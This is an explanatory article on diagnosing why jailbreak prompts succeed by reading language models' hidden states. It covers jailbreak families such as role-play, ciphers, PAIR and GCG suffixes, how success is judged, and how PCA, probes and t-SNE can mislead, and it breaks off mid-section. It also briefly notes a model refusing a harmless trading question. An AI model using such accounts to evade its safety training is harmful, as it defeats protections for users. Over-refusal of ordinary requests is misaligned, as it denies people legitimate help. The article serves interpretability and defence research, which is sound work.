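# Diagnosing why jailbreak prompts succeed from a language model's hidden states, with and without access to its internals

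## Background: refusal, jailbreaks and hidden states

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A user who asks plainly for help with a crime usually gets a short refusal, but may get a full answer after wrapping the request in a story, translating it, or adding a string of odd characters. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, classifies 272 studies of attacks, defences, benchmarks and datasets.

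Much of that work concerns which prompts succeed and how to block them. One way to study why a given prompt succeeds is to look inside the model. While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers record these, reduce each one to a point on a line or a chart, and check whether the point for a jailbreak prompt has moved out of the area where refused prompts lie. If it has, they often take the move to be the reason the model complied. How far that interpretation is justified depends on how a model processes text, what safety training changes, and what counts as a successful jailbreak.

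### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates every vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state; "activation" is a synonym. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

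$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where *t* is the position of the token and *l* the layer. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each position by itself. Both terms add to the vector that was already there, so a hidden state is a running sum of contributions from all the layers below it.

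In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the third token's hidden state cannot carry information from the tenth. Diagnostics usually read the hidden states at the end of the prompt because only those can carry information from all of it.

After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other reply, and computes the probabilities for the refusal's first token from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

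A model with 32 layers produces 640 hidden states for a 20-token prompt, one per token at each layer, and a typical figure shows only one of them.

### The chat template

A chat model receives more than the user typed. The software wraps the message in a chat template, a fixed format with special tokens that mark whose turn it is. For a harmless question the sequence looks like this:

| Part of the sequence | Content | Position to note |
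|---|---|---|
| Opening of the template | a marker that opens the user's turn | |
| The user's text | How do I boil an egg? | the last token, here the question mark, is the instruction-end position |
| Closing of the template | a marker that ends the user's turn, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn | the last token is the template-end position |

The chat template for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, closes the instruction with a single short marker, while the template for its successor, Llama 3, adds a header that names the assistant. In both models, the hidden states at the instruction-end and template-end positions can draw on the user's whole message, and everything after the instruction-end position is template text that is the same for every prompt.

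The closing part of the template still affects refusal. Zhao and colleagues gave three open models plain harmful requests with and without it. Llama 2 refused 100% of the requests with it and 85.3% without it, Llama 3 refused 96.0% and 58.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen2 refused 98.0% and 81.3%. The researchers suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed the closing tokens. The unfamiliar format may also contribute, since the models rarely saw prompts without closing tokens in safety training. In either case, researchers who read the hidden state at the instruction-end position may be measuring something different from those who read it at the template-end position.

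### What safety training does

In pre-training, a chat model learns to predict text from a vast and largely unfiltered collection that includes toxic material. Fine-tuning then adapts it to particular tasks, and safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations from human writers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a second model to score them.

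These methods change the model's weights so that refusals become likely after prompts like those in the training data, rather than giving the model a list of forbidden topics to consult. The trained model can refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, presumably because of the verb. The model can also comply with harmful requests, which is the error that jailbreaks exploit.

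Commercial services often use separate filters to screen the user's message or the model's reply. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several such systems. A refusal by a separate filter may leave no trace in the chat model's hidden states, so a diagnosis based on those states covers only the model's own refusals.

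### The main families of jailbreak

Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack through prompts "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". On that definition a jailbreak can fail, and most hidden-state studies compare failures with successes. The families that recur in those studies are these:

- Role-play templates place the request inside a prepared text that gives the model a persona or a fictional setting.
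- Persuasion rephrases the request with devices that people use on one another, such as emotional appeals and claims of authority.
- Encoding and translation change the surface of the request, with a cipher or a less common language, and leave its content recoverable.
- Automated rewriting has a second language model propose a wording, read the target's reply and revise; PAIR is a common example.
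- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often unreadable, that a search algorithm appends to the request; the best-known algorithm, GCG, relies on the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output.

The families overlap. For example, AutoDAN, which appears in several of the studies, runs a genetic search that starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts. Hong and colleagues therefore allow a method to have more than one label.

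Vassilev and colleagues give two general reasons why handwritten jailbreaks work. Some, such as role-play, set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others, such as ciphers, put the request in a form that the safety training did not cover but the model can still process. The two mechanisms could produce quite different hidden states. A cipher might keep the model from representing the request as harmful at all, whereas role-play might leave that representation in place and weaken only the refusal.

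### How researchers judge success

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge counts as having produced the harmful answer. For a set *S* of requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} Y(s)$$

where *Y(s)* is 1 if the judge labels the reply to request *s* as harmful and 0 if not. The formula is trivial and the difficulty is all in *Y*.

The judge that takes the least compute searches the reply for stock phrases, such as the opening words of an apology, and counts it as a refusal if it contains one. Hong and colleagues point out that this measures format, so it counts a harmless reply as a successful jailbreak if the reply lacks the phrases, and misses a harmful reply that starts with a disclaimer. Lin and colleagues used phrase matching only as a first pass, on the first 32 tokens of the reply. If it found no refusal, they passed a longer reply of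 up to 512 tokens to a language model fine-tuned as a judge.

These judges' verdicts can change with the description of the forbidden behaviour they are given. Hong and colleagues ran the same saved replies to one attack twice through HarmBench, a widely used judge that assesses each reply alongside such a description. With the full jailbreak prompt as the description, the judge marked 83% to 94% of the replies as harmful, depending on which helper model had written the attack. With the original plain request, it marked 3% to 18%. Success rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the judges received the same kind of input. The same is true of plots of hidden states whose points are labelled "succeeded" and "failed".

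Lin and colleagues count a jailbreak as failed if the model refuses or if it gives an unrelated reply. An unrelated reply occurs when an optimised suffix distorts the request so much that the model answers a different question. Hong and colleagues measured a related effect across 16 attacks. On five fairly small models that they ran themselves, the attack turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases, against 4.2% on six commercial and other hosted models. In some of the small-model cases, the model could not make sense of the rewritten request. There is no particular reason to expect the hidden states of such prompts to lie near those of refused prompts, so a chart that gives all failures one colour mixes refused prompts with misunderstood ones.

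Successful jailbreaks can also mislead, because the model might have answered the plain request anyway. The same five models gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the plain requests, although half of these requests were chosen because models tend to answer them. If a model would answer the plain request, we can't learn how a jailbreak overcomes refusal from its answer to the jailbreak version. A sound comparison needs a request that the model refuses in its plain version and answers on topic in its jailbreak version.

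### Levels of access

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets them read, and usually change, the model's weights, hidden states and gradients.

Vassilev and colleagues, writing about machine learning in general, also use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. The narrower sense, also used in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), fits chat models better because some providers return token probabilities with each reply. All three terms describe how much access a person has to a model. Llama 3, for example, is white-box to someone who has downloaded it and black-box to someone who uses it through a website. Hidden states are available only with white-box access, so the pictures of them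 come from open models.

### The diagnostic argument

Lin and colleagues give a typical example of this reasoning. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless plain requests as anchor prompts and reduced their hidden states to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then plotted the jailbreak prompts on the same axes. In the Llama models, the harmful and harmless anchors formed separate clusters, and successful jailbreaks lay on average further towards the harmless cluster than failed ones did. They therefore hypothesized that moving a harmful prompt in that direction "can effectively increase the possibility of jailbreaking the model".

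That is a claim about probability. To say of a particular prompt that it succeeded *because* it left the refusal region, the part of hidden-state space where refused prompts lie, takes an argument with four premises:

1. The chosen view of the hidden states separates refused from answered prompts by something that bears on refusal.
2. Successful jailbreaks lie outside the refused side, where the plain request lay inside.
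3. That shift is what stopped the refusal.
4. The finding holds beyond the prompts, attacks and models measured.

Separation alone is weak support for premise 1. With thousands of coordinates, the vectors for two lists of prompts can separate because the lists differ in length, topic or punctuation, and harmful and harmless lists often differ in all three unless someone matches them. Lin and colleagues chose anchors with similar formats and lengths for this reason. Even with good matching, the axis might track whether the request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it, and a model can refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

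Premise 2 can be tested by measurement, but comparing averages is not enough. The centre of the successful group can move a long way even if many individual successes stay among the refused prompts. A success can also lie further along than the typical failure and still be inside the region.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is causal. The model computes the first token of its reply from the hidden states at the template-end position. Those states will therefore tend to differ between prompts the model is about to answer and prompts it is about to refuse, whatever produced the difference. The shift could cause the compliance, but it could also be a late sign of something that happened in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, or a side effect of the extra text that the jailbreak added. A picture of the hidden states cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that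 changes the hidden state, keeps the prompt fixed and checks whether the reply changes might.

The initial evidence for premise 4 is narrow. Lin and colleagues plotted three attack methods on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues studied three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and warn that their findings may not hold for larger ones. The explanation can still be right for the cases measured if premise 4 is false, but if premise 3 is false, only a correlation remains, which might be useful for detecting jailbreaks but does not explain them.

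## How hidden states are turned into a picture

The first two premises of the diagnostic argument depend on a picture of the model's hidden states. To make one, a researcher chooses which prompts to run, which layer and token position to read, which of the recorded vectors set the axes, and how to project. These choices can change whether the same jailbreak on the same model appears next to the harmless prompts or far away from them.

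### Recording the vectors

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, one harmful and one harmless. They kept 100 of each, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. Lin and colleagues later took their anchor prompts from this set. To make the picture, a script runs each prompt through the model under study once and saves one hidden state. If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, 200 prompts give a table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns.

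Zheng and colleagues read the top layer at the last token of the input. They expected this vector to combine what the model has computed about the query with what it is about to reply. They also chose it because the model maps it linearly to next-token scores, which suits a linear method such as PCA. But a vector this close to the reply will tend to differ between refusals and answers in any case, which limits what the picture can show.

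Other studies use different token positions. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) plots harmful and harmless questions using hidden states at the instruction-end position, from layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and layer 20 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Lin and colleagues describe their position as the "last input text token", which could mean the instruction-end or the template-end position. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm, averages the final-layer vectors over all tokens in the prompt. Averaging may dilute the signal. In tests for the jailbreak detector *SALLIE* (2026), the last token's hidden state gave better detection than the average in three of four settings.

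The picture can look very different depending on which layer is plotted. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plots Llama 2's hidden states for 150 prompts per category at layers 5, 10 and 15. Successful jailbreaks lie between the harmful and harmless clusters at layer 5 and close to the harmful prompts by layer 15. A reader might conclude from layer 5 alone that the attack had disguised the request, and from layer 15 alone that it had not. Readers also can't safely track a point across the plots as if the axes stayed the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who present a visual tool for diagnosing jailbreaks in *NeuroBreak*, warn that vectors from different layers are not directly comparable.

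### Principal component analysis

Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the recorded vectors that will fix the axes. PCA starts by subtracting their mean and computing the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair:

$$\bar h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i,\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top$$

The principal components are the unit-length eigenvectors of this matrix, in order of their eigenvalues:

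$$Cv_k=\lambda_k v_k,\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $v_k$. No direction has more variance than $v_1$, and no direction at right angles to $v_1$ has more than $v_2$. The explained variance of a component is its share of the total, $\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$. To draw the picture, the researcher puts the first two components side by side in a matrix $V=[v_1\;v_2]$ and maps every vector to two numbers:

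$$g(h)=V^\top(h-\bar h)$$

These formulas don't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so the first component separates the two groups only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation. Lin and colleagues therefore wanted anchors that differ in harmfulness and little else. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so left and right in such a plot have no meaning until someone marks the anchors.

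Suppose a toy model's hidden states have three coordinates. Two harmful anchors are at (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0), and two harmless anchors are at (−4, 1, 0) and (−4, −1, 0). The mean is zero, the variances of the three coordinates are 16, 1 and 0, and the covariances are all zero. The first component therefore points along coordinate one and explains 16/17 (94%) of the variance, while the second points along coordinate two and explains the remaining 1/17. A plot of these two components shows the harmful and harmless anchors as separate clusters and preserves all the variance.

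Now add a group of jailbreak prompts centred at (−1, 0, 6). The map sends the centre to (−1, 0). In the plot it lies 3 units from the harmless centre and 5 from the harmful one, on the harmless side of the midpoint. The true distances are

$$\sqrt{3^2+6^2}\approx 6.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{5^2+6^2}\approx 7.8$$

The jailbreak is far from both groups, and much further from the harmless centre than any harmless anchor is. Projecting it onto the plane keeps 1 of its squared length of 37 and drops the other 36, or 97%. A reader couldn't detect this loss from the plot, because the plane explains 100% of the variance in the prompts used to define it.

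Both anchor centres lie in the plane, so the missing coordinate adds the same amount, 36, to both squared distances. The plot therefore correctly shows that the point is nearer to the harmless centre, but it exaggerates how much nearer. It also makes the point look as if it lies among the harmless prompts, when it is only nearer to their centre than to the harmful one.

Zheng and colleagues give the general version of this bookkeeping. If $U$ holds the directions at right angles to the plane, then for any two hidden states $x$ and $x_0$

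$$\|x-x_0\|^2=\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|^2+\|U^\top(x-x_0)\|^2$$

The first term is what a plot can show, and the second is what it drops. They needed the identity to tune a safety prompt, which is text placed before the user's query to make the model more cautious. The tuning was meant to move hidden states in a chosen direction within a low-dimensional space. When they controlled only that space, both the information in the other directions and the quality of the model's text degraded, so they added a penalty on the second term. The same identity applies to arrows like those in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026), which mark the dominant shift of prompts after an attack. An arrow's length measures only the part of the shift that lies in the plane of the plot.

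In real models, a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of the variance, even among the anchor prompts used to fit its axes. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues report that the first two components explain 46.4% and 4.0% of the variance, so the plot omits about half of the variance among the anchors. Of the variance it retains, 86% is between the harmful and harmless groups, which is good evidence that the horizontal axis tracks the contrast they built in. Zheng and colleagues fitted PCA on eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, and the first two components together explained between 23% (Code Llama) and 55% (Llama 2) of the variance. For the more varied prompts in *PluriHarms*, the first 42 components explained 64% of the variance and the first 119 explained 95%, though this analysis used averaged rather than last-token vectors.

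### Which prompts fix the axes

Lin and colleagues fitted PCA on the anchors alone, which keeps the axes fixed when another attack is added to the plot. The drawback is that the plot doesn't show anything a jailbreak does in a direction where the anchors barely vary, as in the toy model.

The alternative is to include the jailbreaks in the fit. Add four jailbreak points to the four anchors, two at (−1, 1, 6) and two at (−1, −1, 6). The mean moves to (−0.5, 0, 3) and the covariance matrix becomes

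$$C=\begin{pmatrix}8.25&0&-1.5\\0&1&0\\-1.5&0&9\end{pmatrix}$$

Its leading eigenvector is about (0.62, 0, −0.79) and explains 56% of the variance. The second is about (0.79, 0, 0.62) and explains 39%. The plane now contains coordinates one and three, so the plot shows the jailbreaks as a third cluster at its true distances from the other two, 6.7 and 7.8. But the horizontal axis can no longer be read as a scale from harmful to harmless. The harmful centre is at 5.1 on this axis, the harmless centre at 0.2 and the jailbreaks at −2.7, so a reader who took it for such a scale would conclude that the jailbreaks are less harmful than the harmless prompts.

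The tilt depends on how many jailbreaks the researcher included. With one point at each position instead of two, the first component is about (0.93, 0, −0.36), much closer to the original axis. A similar effect appears in *Watch the Weights* (2025), a study of monitoring fine-tuned models. For the same model and trigger, PCA separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the fit included 313 harmful prompts containing the trigger, but not when it included only 10.

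A third option is to pair each jailbreak with the plain request it came from, subtract one hidden state from the other, and run PCA on the differences. The subtraction removes much of what the two versions share, such as the topic. In the toy model, (−1, 1, 6) minus (4, 1, 0) is (−5, 0, 6), and the other pair gives the same vector. Standard PCA subtracts the mean difference first, so it would find no variance here. PCA of differences is therefore suited to showing how the shifts vary between attacks. The mean difference gives the average shift, and a plot of the original vectors shows where the prompts landed.

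The difference between paired hidden states still includes everything the second version adds, including the effects of extra length. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) ran PCA on differences between pairs of words in the first layer of Gemma 2 and found that the leading component mainly encoded the difference in length between the words' last tokens. Jailbreak prompts are usually much longer than the requests inside them, so the leading component of their differences may also mainly reflect length.

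| Vectors that fix the axes (toy model) | First component | What happens to the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Four anchors | (1, 0, 0) | appears 3 from the harmless centre and 5 from the harmful one |
| Four anchors, two jailbreaks | (0.93, 0, −0.36) | third cluster, true distances; first axis slightly tilted |
| Four anchors, four jailbreaks | (0.62, 0, −0.79) | third cluster, true distances; first axis mixes harm with the attack |
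| Differences between pairs | none, since the two shifts are identical | only the mean, (−5, 0, 6), describes the shift |

Researchers also use other fitting sets. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) takes the first component of safe prompts alone and flags prompts whose hidden states deviate from it in angle, so its axis describes only how safe prompts vary. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, fits PCA separately for each panel of its opening figure. Each panel can be read on its own, but positions cannot be compared across panels.

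The choice of fitting set may also contribute to apparent disagreements between studies. In *HSF*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted PCA to harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts together on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found the jailbreaks closer to the harmful prompts, whereas Lin and colleagues stressed movement towards the harmless ones. The different axes are unlikely to explain all of this, because Qian and colleagues plotted successful and failed attacks in the same colour, and a group can move towards the harmless cluster and still end up nearer the harmful one.

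### Directions from labels: difference of means and probes

Since PCA ignores the labels, many researchers compute a direction from them. The simplest is the difference of means. With $A$ the set of harmless anchors and $R$ the set of harmful ones,

$$d=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}h_i-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}h_i,\qquad s(h)=\frac{d^\top(h-m)}{\|d\|}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two means and $s(h)$ is the position of a prompt along the line. In the toy model $d$ is (−8, 0, 0), the harmless centre scores 4, the harmful centre −4, and the jailbreak 1. The direction exists whether or not harm is the largest source of variation, which is its main advantage over a principal component. It also serves for steering, where researchers add such a vector to the hidden states as the model runs.

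Lin and colleagues combine the two methods. They project the anchors onto the PCA plane, compute the mean of each group there, and call the unit vector from the harmful centre to the harmless one the acceptance direction. They then measure how far jailbreaks lie from each centre along that direction. This reduces thousands of coordinates to two, and then two to one, so a jailbreak at zero distance from a centre along the line can still be any distance from it at right angles to the line.

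How much information the first reduction loses depends on how many components are kept. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) classified texts by difference of means, both in the full space and after reducing the vectors to 64 principal components, and found no meaningful loss. This suggests that 64 components can be enough, though on a different task, and is little evidence that two would be.

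A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. The usual kind is logistic regression:

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best predict the labels. The boundary is the flat surface where $w^\top h+b=0$ and the predicted probability is one half, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. Unlike the difference of means, a probe can give less weight to a coordinate that differs between the groups but is noisy within them.

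The boundary's meaning depends on the labels used to fit it. Zheng and colleagues reduced hidden states to four principal components and trained two logistic regressions on them, one to predict whether a query was harmful and the other to predict how often the model refused it over 20 sampled replies. The two boundaries had different slopes because the models answered some harmful queries and refused some harmless ones.

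A probe trained on plain requests can classify them almost perfectly and still give arbitrary results on a jailbreak that moves the hidden state somewhere new. In the toy model, all the anchors have zero in coordinate three, so the training data don't constrain that coordinate's weight. The weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both classify every anchor correctly as harmful or harmless. On the jailbreak at (−1, 0, 6), the first gives −1, which counts as harmless, and the second gives 5, which counts as harmful. Most training methods penalise large weights and would set the third to zero, but that choice isn't based on evidence about the jailbreak.

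Zhang and colleagues use a probe to draw the picture itself. They trained a linear probe at each layer on 3,600 samples from a benchmark of attack prompts and tested it on 400 more. Accuracy rose from a low of 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. NeuroBreak can draw an ordinary PCA plot, but it also offers a second layout. Its horizontal axis is the position along the probe's weight vector, so the decision boundary is a vertical line and the distance to it can be read off directly. To get the vertical axis, the software removes that direction from the hidden states and takes the first principal component of what is left:

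$$x=\hat w^\top h,\qquad y=u^\top\!\left(h-(\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w\right)$$

with $\hat w$ the weight vector scaled to unit length and $u$ the leading component of the remainder.

In the toy model, a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and a remainder fitted on all eight points would place the harmful centre at (4, 0), the harmless centre at (−4, 0) and the jailbreaks at (−1, 6), ignoring the constant that PCA subtracts. This is arguably the most informative plot so far, because the horizontal axis keeps its meaning and the vertical axis shows the detour. If the remainder were fitted on the anchors alone, the vertical axis would be coordinate two and the detour would again be invisible.

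The probe was trained to produce the horizontal separation, so that separation has to be judged by the probe's accuracy on prompts outside the training set, not by how clean the plot looks. The meaning of "harmful" also differs between plots. All the probe's training prompts came from attacks on harmful questions, so its label presumably records whether the model's reply was harmful. In one of the case studies, successful jailbreaks drifted towards the harmful side in the middle layers, while in Lin and colleagues' plots they lie further towards the harmless anchors. These results need not conflict, because the probe's axis is about the reply, while the axis in Lin and colleagues' plots is about the request.

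### What t-SNE distances mean

Some studies use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in place of PCA. It has no axes to interpret. It turns distances between hidden states into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour, does the same for the points on the page, and moves the points on the page until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the definitions:

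$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|h_j-h_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|h_k-h_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the position of prompt $i$ on the page, and the width $\sigma_i$ follows from a setting called perplexity, which controls roughly how many neighbours count. The algorithm averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, divides by the number of points to get $p_{ij}$, and minimises $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

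t-SNE tends to place close neighbours in the data close together on the page, but longer distances are much less reliable. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) notes that t-SNE tends to keep the order of distances but not their values, that the size of a cluster on the page means little, and that results vary from run to run.

Bergam and colleagues prove the stronger result that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the set of plots t-SNE can produce. The constant multiplies the top and bottom of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels. For the toy anchors, squared distances are 4 within a group and 64 or 68 between groups. Adding 10,000 to each changes the distances from 2 and about 8 to about 100.02 and 100.3, so the groups almost disappear, but the possible plots are exactly the same. The gap between two clusters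 in a plot therefore doesn't measure the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in the model.

They also show that t-SNE cannot depict a point as extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from ordinary customers, while t-SNE mixed them in. A jailbreak whose hidden state is far from those of all plain requests is an outlier of this sort. A single point can also distort the whole t-SNE plot. Adding one at the mean of two well-separated clusters turned the plot into a shapeless blob.

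This affects how to interpret the t-SNE plots in *TERM*, where jailbreak families spread over several areas and no single region contains them all. The finding may well be right, but the lack of a common cluster in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence for it. t-SNE also arranges all points jointly and yields no map $g$, so it provides no fixed axes on which to place a new jailbreak, whereas PCA fitted on anchors does.

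### A few very large coordinates

Because PCA finds the directions with the most variance, a coordinate with large values that differ between prompts can dominate the plot. Suppose we add a fourth coordinate to the toy model that is 510 for one harmful and one harmless anchor and 490 for the other two. Its variance is 100. The first component now points along this coordinate and explains 85% of the variance (100/117), while harm drops to the second component with 14%. The plot explains 99% of the variance, but its main axis is unrelated to harm. The difference of means is still (−8, 0, 0, 0), because the fourth coordinate has the same average in both groups. A coordinate that was 500 for every prompt would have no effect despite its size, because PCA subtracts the mean.

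In language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values at particular tokens, called "massive activations". Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten open models on encyclopedia text and found that these activations caused the first principal component to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this component alone predicted almost none of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next token (an $R^2$ of 0.04, against 0.67 for the whole hidden state). But deleting it more than tripled the model's prediction error, so it isn't noise.

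The effect depends on the layer. In the small model Pythia-160M, the first component's share was 5% at the input, about 93% at layers 3 to 5 and 64% at the last layer. It fell to 6% after the normalisation step that follows the last layer, so "last layer" vectors can be very different depending on whether they were taken before or after that step.

The problem also depends on the token and the model family. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Jailbreak diagnostics usually read the end of the prompt, so plots for Llama models may avoid the worst of the problem. Results from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. They read the last token at the top layer, and the first component explained 20% to 37% of the variance in their eight models, well below 97%. The risk looks more serious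 for Qwen's middle layers, although measurements over running text do not show how much the large values vary between prompts at one fixed position.

Other measurements vary widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values near 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models with very large middle-layer values, only one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance at those depths, while in models without them it took hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found less concentrated variance, with an average of about 9% in the largest single coordinate and 19% in the top five.

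Reading only the last token does not avoid every outlier. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows that the same coordinates take extreme values at all positions, with the most extreme at the first. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies last-layer coordinates that are extreme for most inputs and traces them to a tendency to predict frequent words. A plot of last-layer states could therefore separate prompts partly by how common the reply's likely first word is, which matters here because refusals tend to open with the same few words.

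If the clusters remain after two simple checks, clipping and rescaling, large coordinates are probably not what separates them. *Latent Performance Profiling* clips the five most variable coordinates at three standard deviations and repeats the analysis. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies standard scaling before PCA, which normally gives every coordinate the same variance. The drawback of scaling is that it gives trivial coordinates as much weight as important ones. In the four-coordinate toy model, it would leave three equal variances and no leading component.

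### What a figure should state

A reader can judge a plot of hidden states only if its author supplies five things:

- The layer, and for the last layer whether the vectors come from before or after the final normalisation. One or two neighbouring layers should give a similar plot.
- The token position, as instruction-end or template-end. "Last token" is ambiguous.
- The fitting set, with the number of prompts from each group, and whether the author rescaled the coordinates.
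- The explained variance of each axis, together with some evidence of what the axis tracks, such as the share of its variance that lies between the labelled groups.
- The distance from the plane for each group in the plot, including those that played no part in the fit.

The last of these takes one line to compute. For a hidden state $h$, the share of its squared length that the plot drops is

$$\rho(h)=1-\frac{\|g(h)\|^2}{\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

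In the toy model with four anchors, $\rho$ is 0 for every anchor and 0.97 for the centre of the jailbreaks. Real anchors will not score 0, so a useful baseline is a set of plain requests kept out of the fit. If those lose half of their squared length and the jailbreaks lose nine tenths, the axes are a poor guide to where the jailbreaks are. The author can also measure distances in the full space, as *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) does for models that take images as well as text. Its PCA plot separates jailbreaks from both refused and harmless inputs, and distances to the centre of the jailbreak group in the full space show the same separation. Without such a check, an anchors-only plot can support the claim that a jailbreak moved in a certain direction, but not that it ended up among the harmless prompts.

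## What counts as a refusal region

A researcher needs a rule for which hidden states belong to the refusal region to decide whether a jailbreak prompt has left it. Published studies use four kinds of rule. The table applies each one to the toy model from the previous section, where the harmful anchors are centred at (4, 0, 0), the harmless anchors at (−4, 0, 0), and the jailbreaks at (−1, 0, 6). It assumes that the model refuses the harmful anchors and answers the harmless ones.

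| Kind of region | A hidden state belongs to it if | The toy jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | it lies close to the average hidden state of refused prompts | outside: 7.8 from the centre, while every refused anchor is 1 from it |
| Side of a boundary | a classifier puts it on the refused side | outside with weights (1, 0, 0), inside with weights (1, 0, 1) |
| Position along one direction | its coordinate along that direction is high enough | at −1, where refused anchors are at 4 and answered ones at −4 |
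| Several directions | some combination of its coordinates along them is high enough | down from 4 to −1 on coordinate one, up from 0 to 6 on coordinate three |

A prompt can be outside the refused cluster without being in the answered one, and the toy jailbreak is far from both. A boundary doesn't allow for this, because every hidden state lies on one side or the other. A direction gives only a number, so someone has to choose the value at which a prompt counts as having left the refusal region. With several directions, a prompt can leave the region along one but not another, and whether it counts as having left then depends on how the model combines them.

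### A boundary between refused and answered prompts

Zheng and colleagues fitted a boundary to find out why safety prompts make models refuse more often. The prompts might help models tell harmful queries from harmless ones, or models might already tell them apart and the prompts might only make refusal more likely. The researchers ran their matched "How to" questions through eight chat models, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. In the PCA plots, harmful and harmless queries were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap, but it did change the models' behaviour. With the official Llama 2 safety prompt, Mistral-Instruct v0.1's compliance with harmful queries fell from 65% to 20%, and Llama 2's refusals of harmless queries rose from 4% to 21%.

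To connect the plots with this behaviour, they used the logistic regression that predicts how often a model refuses a query. With $g(h)$ the projection onto the first four principal components, its score is

$$f_r(h)=w_r^\top g(h)+b_r$$

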